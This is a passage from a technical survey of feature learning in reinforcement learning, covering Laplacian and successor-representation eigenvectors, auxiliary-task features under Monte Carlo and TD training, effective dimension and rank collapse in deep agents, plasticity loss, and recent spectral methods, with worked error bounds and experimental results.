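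Fitting the weight to returns that weren't used to learn the feature makes the formula valid again, but it doesn't always improve the prediction. If the agent learns the feature from 20 of the 40 returns and fits the weight to the other 20, the error falls to 0.05 when V is zero but rises to about 0.2 for the ring's actual V.

### Eigenvectors learned from transitions

An agent can learn smooth Laplacian eigenvectors without building a graph. It trains a network with k outputs on the graph drawing objective, which makes each output change as little as possible from one state to the next while keeping the outputs uncorrelated and their mean squares equal to 1. Half the average squared change, summed over the outputs, cannot fall below λ₁ + … + λₖ, the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian. Let η be the amount by which this quantity exceeds its minimum for the learned features.

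Giorgi and colleagues bound the resulting error in the average-reward setting, where v is the value function and r̄ is the reward minus its long-run average:

‖v − v̂ₖ‖ ≤ ‖r̄‖/√(λ₂λₖ₊₁) + ‖v‖√(2η/(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)).

Here v̂ₖ is the projection of v onto the learned features. The first term is the earlier bound on the truncation error, and the second bounds the feature-learning error.

The eigenvalue gap λₖ₊₁ − λₖ appears in the bound because the training objective distinguishes eigenvectors only by their eigenvalues. Let m be the sum of the squared lengths of the parts of the first k eigenvectors missing from the learned span. Since the learned span also has k dimensions, later eigenvectors must make up the same amount of it, which raises the objective by at least (λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)m. Therefore m is at most η/(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ). The difference between the two projections multiplies a vector's length by at most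 √m, so the bound holds without the factor of 2.

When the gap is small, training must be very accurate. On a ring of 400 states with 21 features, the gap is 0.0026 and the minimum of the objective is 0.095. To limit the feature-learning term to a tenth of ‖v‖, training must bring the objective within about 0.014% of its minimum. Gaps are larger when the environment has a clear cluster structure. If k rooms are joined by narrow doors, the first k eigenvalues are small and the next one is much larger, so replacing any of the k intended features with a later one clearly raises the objective.

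The bound becomes infinite at a tie because perfect training can then produce features of very different quality. On the four-state ring with two features, the objective has the same value whether the features include the useful contrast between states 1 and 3 or the useless one between states 2 and 4. Giorgi and colleagues give a finite bound for ties by counting only the eigenvectors before the tie, which on this ring means only the constant one.

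For some rewards, errors in the learned features can also reduce the error in approximating the value function v. If the agent tries to learn only the constant feature on this ring but mixes in some of the contrast between states 1 and 3, it approximates v better because v contains that contrast. The bound covers the worst case over rewards.

The theorem assumes exact weights, meaning that the agent can compute the projection of v onto the learned features exactly. It therefore leaves out estimation error and any dependence between the features and the data used to fit the weights. It also takes η as given, without specifying how many transitions the agent needs to reach it. Giorgi and colleagues list both gaps as future work. If the agent fitted the weights to fresh, unbiased samples of v, the earlier formula for estimation error would apply to the learned features.

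Dubail and colleagues do account for the number of transitions. Their method estimates P by counting, computes the shifted successor representation PʲΨ, and keeps its top k singular vectors. Their bound on the largest error in any row adds an estimation term to the earlier approximation term, √(τₖ₊₁ξ). The estimation term is proportional to

τ₁/(τₖ(τₖ − τₖ₊₁)) × max(j, 1/(1 − γ))² × √(log(kN/δ)/Z),

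where the τ are now the singular values of PʲΨ, N is the number of state-action pairs and Z is the number of transitions observed from each pair. This form applies when all pairs have equal weight, and it omits factors for the size of the matrix and for how unevenly the policy visits the pairs. As with the Laplacian, a small gap between kept and discarded values makes the features hard to learn.

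The guarantee requires far more samples than is practical. It holds only if the product of the last two factors is at most 1, which takes more than a billion transitions from each pair when γ = 0.99, N = 400, k = 20 and δ = 0.05.

### Features from auxiliary predictions

Another way to learn features is to train them to predict several value functions at once. Each extra prediction, called an auxiliary task, has its own pseudo-reward, or cumulant, and its target is the expected discounted sum of that cumulant. With T tasks, the cumulants form an S-by-T matrix G and the targets are ΨG. The agent trains the features Φ and a k-by-T weight matrix W so that ΦW approximates these targets.

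Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) show in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the learned features depend on how the agent trains the predictions. Monte Carlo training minimises the squared distance between ΦW and ΨG, so the best features span the top k left singular vectors of ΨG. If G is the identity, with one task per state, these are the top k left singular vectors of Ψ, which minimise the average approximation error for an unknown reward.

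TD training replaces the targets with G + γPΦW but treats them as fixed when computing each update. With equal state weights and G equal to the identity, the updates stop when

((I − γP)ΦW − I)Wᵀ = 0 and Φᵀ((I − γP)ΦW − I) = 0.

The second equation implies that the columns of Wᵀ span the same space as the features. The first equation then implies that the columns of (I − γP)Φ lie in that space, so the columns of PΦ do too. The features can therefore stop changing only when their span is an invariant subspace of P, as the span of the Schur basis is.

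Many invariant subspaces satisfy this condition, but the slowest patterns have an advantage. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2021) explain why in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, using a simpler model in which the weights stay fixed at random values, the number of predictions is very large and the reward is zero. The part of the features along an eigenvector with eigenvalue α then shrinks at the rate 1 − γα. On the four-state ring with γ = 0.9, the rates are 0.1 for the constant, 1 for the contrasts and 1.9 for the alternating pattern. After five units of time, 61% of the constant remains but less than 1% of the contrasts. The features shrink towards zero, but their span turns towards the slowest patterns.

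When the agent also trains the weights, Le Lan and colleagues prove a weaker result. They assume that P has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, and that the weights always equal the TD solution for the current features. The span of any k eigenvectors other than the k with the largest eigenvalues is then unstable, so a small disturbance can move the features away from it. This suggests that TD training ends at the top invariant subspace, but doesn't prove that it converges.

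With complex eigenvalues, the features may never converge. On a one-way loop of three states, no two-dimensional invariant subspace contains the constant function, and two features trained by TD keep rotating. Le Lan and colleagues show that this rotation is harmless for the main value function, because the average TD error over random rewards stays the same throughout.

If P is symmetric, the eigenvectors of P are also the singular vectors of Ψ, so the Monte Carlo and TD features agree. Otherwise they can differ, as in the following two-state example. Both states lead to state 2, γ is 0.9, the states have equal weight, and their rewards are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the average squared error with one feature and unlimited data.

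| Learned feature | Value in states 1 and 2 | Error with Monte Carlo weights | Error with TD weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top singular vector (Monte Carlo) | 0.905, 1 | 0.28 | 61 |
| Top invariant subspace (TD) | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 41 |

Each feature does better with the method that produced it. The errors with TD weights are large because equal weighting doesn't match the policy, which stays in state 2. They are still below 91, the error from predicting zero everywhere. Le Lan and colleagues found the same pattern in a four-state room, where the invariant subspace's advantage under TD grew as the left and right singular vectors moved further apart. They note that the invariant subspace isn't always the best choice for TD.

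### Random cumulants

One task per state is impractical in a large environment, so agents often use a smaller number of random cumulants. Le Lan and colleagues bound the effect of this choice on Monte Carlo features. Suppose the entries of G are independent standard normal numbers and there are p = T − k more tasks than features. The expected distance between the learned span and that of the top k singular vectors of Ψ is then at most

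√(k/(p − 1)) × τₖ₊₁/τₖ + (e√T/p) × √(Σ τⱼ²/τₖ²), summed over j > k.

The distance is the sine of the largest angle between the two spans, so it lies between 0 and 1. For large p the bound falls as 1/√p, so halving it takes about four times as many extra tasks.

The bound depends strongly on the singular values. In the fully connected environment with 400 states and γ = 0.99, the bound on the expected distance for one feature is 0.13 with 21 random tasks. On a ring of the same size with 21 features, the bound is still 0.64 with 421 tasks, even though the agent could recover the singular vectors exactly with one task per state. The bound is therefore useful for random cumulants only when a few singular values dominate.

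Le Lan and colleagues first tested the theory without sampling noise by training three features on 30 exact, randomly generated 50-state transition matrices with real eigenvalues. Monte Carlo training recovered the top singular vectors, and TD training recovered the top invariant subspace. Minimising the squared one-step error produced features that differed from both. On random symmetric matrices, the Monte Carlo and TD features agreed, as predicted.

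An experiment in a four-room grid compared several kinds of random cumulant, training five features with 30 random seeds. Orthogonal cumulants worked best for both Monte Carlo and TD when there were enough tasks. Cumulants equal to 1 in some states and 0 in others did worst overall for Monte Carlo, but they did well for TD at many task counts. Normally distributed cumulants did worst for TD at every number of tasks, and scaling each one to length 1 improved them.

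A further test measured reward. The agent trained its features on stored data from the four-room grid or a version of Mountain Car with rare rewards, then learned the task online with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the values of actions by TD. It learned faster with pre-training than from scratch. The two best kinds of cumulant both used information about the dynamics. One set was the top right singular vectors of Ψ, and the other came from clusters of states in a representation trained to predict later states. The result supports cumulants that reflect the dynamics, but a faster rise in reward doesn't show whether approximation or estimation error fell.

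The theory also treats the features as a table with a separate entry for each state and feature. In a neural network, changing the features of one state also changes those of other states.

### Effective dimension in Atari agents

Many deep agents compute their value estimates as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. We can treat those outputs as the feature vector φ(s) and the final layer's weights as w. The features and the policy change during training, and the targets depend on the network's own predictions. The theorem for fixed features and independent returns therefore doesn't cover these agents, but we can still measure the leverage of their features.

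Le Lan and colleagues (2022) estimated the effective dimension of the features learned by five agents on 60 Atari games. The agents were DQN, DQN with the Adam optimiser, Rainbow, IQN and Munchausen-IQN, each with a last hidden layer of 512 units. Because the games have too many states to list, they used batches of 32,768 states from stored games. Across the five agents, a lower effective dimension always went with a higher score. The effective dimension also began to rise partway through training, which Le Lan and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the current value function.

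This is a correlation across only five related agents, which differ in many other ways. A low effective dimension also does not guarantee good performance, since a constant feature has the lowest possible value.

To test for a causal effect, Le Lan and colleagues added a penalty to IQN,

log Σᵢ exp(|φ(sᵢ)|²),

where the sum runs over 32 randomly chosen states. The penalty mainly shortens the longest feature vectors. They trained on 5% of the stored data for 17 games, without further play, so that differences in exploration could not affect the result. The penalty raised the average return on all 17 games and lowered the effective dimension during the first 80 iterations.

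However, the penalty also prevented the large loss of rank in the feature matrix that occurred in ordinary IQN. Higher rank can reduce approximation error by letting the network represent more functions, while lower effective dimension can reduce estimation error. Le Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The penalty isn't a direct measure of leverage either. Halving every feature and doubling the weights leaves the predictions and leverages unchanged but reduces the penalty. Some of the benefit could therefore come from limiting the size of the features.

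### Feature rank and performance

The rank of the feature matrix is a natural measure of how much a network can represent. In practice, the exact rank is rarely below the number of units, so researchers often use the effective rank, the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99% of the sum of all of them. Kumar and co-authors observed in 2020 that the effective rank of deep agents trained by TD on stored data could collapse, often together with performance.

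Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested whether this link between rank and performance was general. They trained agents on stored data from Atari, the DeepMind Lab 3D environment and small diagnostic tasks. When they varied only the learning rate of one algorithm on Atari, networks with higher rank scored higher. When they included more models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed rank matched the best networks from the first comparison, and some with high rank performed poorly.

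Experiments on the Atari games Asterix and Gravitar covered 256 configurations, which used either rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, or tanh units, which output a smooth value between −1 and 1. Rank and score were strongly correlated in networks with rectified units but not in networks with tanh units. Changing from rectified to tanh units raised the final effective rank by about 67, while cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten lowered it by about 54.

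The meaning of low rank also depends on the stage of training. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases of training with rectified units. The rank first drops sharply, without lasting harm, while the agent learns simple behaviour. It then rises as the agent learns more complex behaviour. With long training it can collapse again, often together with the score, as many units stop responding to any input. Low rank can therefore occur both in a slow learner that is still in the first phase and in a fast one that has reached the third.

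When Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQN on only 5% of the Atari data, both rank and performance collapsed severely. Le Lan and colleagues also used 5% of the data in their penalty experiment, so the improvement might come more from preventing this collapse than from reducing estimation error.

Features with low rank can still have a small approximation error. A single feature equal to the value function V represents V exactly, so a network could lose nearly all its rank without losing accuracy on its current target. The low rank would become a problem when the policy changes and the network has to represent a different value function.

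### Rank and the loss of plasticity

Recent work studies this cost as loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new targets. Two common signs are rank collapse and dormant units, which barely respond to any input. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separate these signs from the growth of value estimates. They analysed 612 training runs on simulated robots, mostly with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy alongside its value estimates. The value networks were unusually wide and had no normalisation, a stress test that made failures common enough to study.

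On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, networks with more than three quarters of their units dormant kept learning, even with 16 updates per environment step. None of these runs triggered a guard that stops training when the loss or the value estimates explode. On Walker2d and Ant with four updates per step, the guard stopped some runs but not others that differed only in random seed. The table shows how well measurements at step 15,000 predicted which runs the guard would stop by step 80,000. Each number is the probability that a method ranks a stopped run above one that continued, so 0.5 is chance.

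| Measurement | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth of the value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in rank after learning starts | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Fraction of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Dormant units did not usefully predict failure, but the fall in rank predicted it about as well as the growth of the value estimates did. The two tend to start at about the same time, so this doesn't show that rank loss causes the failure. The collapse on HalfCheetah may still have hurt performance, because periodically resetting the value network led to higher final returns in all six paired comparisons.

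Preventing the explosion didn't guarantee a better agent either. With layer normalisation, which rescales the activity of each layer, none of 32 Walker2d runs triggered the guard, compared with 17 of 32 without it. But the median return was lower with layer normalisation than without it.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained soft actor-critic on three control tasks with varying noise in the observations and actions. On the two harder tasks, methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust, and their advantage grew with observation noise. Noise could speed up plasticity loss on harder tasks but help prevent it on easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, unstable TD learning was a bigger problem than gradual plasticity loss. Remedies that help separately may not help together, since combining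 resets with layer normalisation was worse than using resets alone at every level of observation noise.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) gives a theoretical account of plasticity loss with two causes. It focuses on one of them, the weakening of the gradients used to update the network's weights, and proposes a remedy called Sample Weight Decay. Rank alone would not capture this cause, because a network's features can be able to represent a new target even when its gradients are too weak to learn it.

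These studies measure rank, dormancy, value growth and reward, but not approximation or estimation error. Separating the two errors in a deep agent would require an accurate estimate of V across many states, for example from many extra returns under a frozen policy.

### Recent spectral methods

Other recent methods train a network to learn spectral features directly. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the assumption that the transition probabilities have low rank, so that

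P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀm(s′)

for a feature vector φ(s, a) and another vector m(s′), each with k entries. The expected value of the next state is then φ(s, a)ᵀΣ m(s′)V(s′), which is linear in the features for any V. If the reward is also linear in them, the features represent the action values of every policy exactly. The agent can learn φ from transitions and use reinforcement learning only for the weights.

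Under this assumption the approximation error is zero, leaving only the feature-learning and estimation errors. But exact low rank is a strong requirement. The transition matrix of the 400-state ring has rank 398, so factorising it exactly would require almost one feature per state. *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes learning separate factors for states and actions, instead of one set of features for each state-action pair, to find additional structure.

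Forward-backward representations instead learn a low-rank version of the successor representation for a whole family of policies. Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction*, split the error of this approximation into τₖ₊₁, the smallest error possible with k features, and the amount by which the learned version exceeds it. The largest error in the optimal action values is at most

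(2√N × largest |reward|/(1 − γ)) × (learning error + τₖ₊₁),

where N is the number of state-action pairs. More features reduce τₖ₊₁ but can increase the learning error.

The experiments were consistent with this tradeoff. In a continuous four-room maze, raising the number of features from 25 to 400 increased the Bellman error without improving the agent's returns. Azad and colleagues attribute this to fast-changing parts of the successor representation, which are hard to predict and cause errors that bootstrapping spreads.

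Their remedy is to repeat each action for several steps. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a pattern has eigenvalue 0.9. In a symmetric environment, its singular value is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 6.9. If ten repetitions replace 0.9 with 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and the discount per decision stays at 0.95, the pattern's singular value falls to 1.5, while the constant pattern's stays at 20. Fewer features then give the same truncation error. Five to ten repetitions worked best in the four-room maze, but too many removed details the agent needed.

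Repeating each action for ten steps also changes the problem. With a discount of 0.95 per decision, it extends the agent's effective horizon from 20 steps to about 195. Azad and colleagues therefore compared settings with similar horizons, and repetition with a lower discount per decision still worked better. But an agent that can't change its action for ten steps may react too late, and their error bound includes a separate term for the resulting loss.

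Tang and colleagues learn features for the delayed part of the advantage function from transitions without rewards, using TD predictions forwards and backwards in time. They show that even when truncation leaves a large error, a small enough shift towards actions with higher predicted advantage is guaranteed to increase the expected return, provided that the reward depends only on the state and the retained features capture any part of the advantage. The guarantee assumes exact features, so it covers truncation but not feature-learning error.
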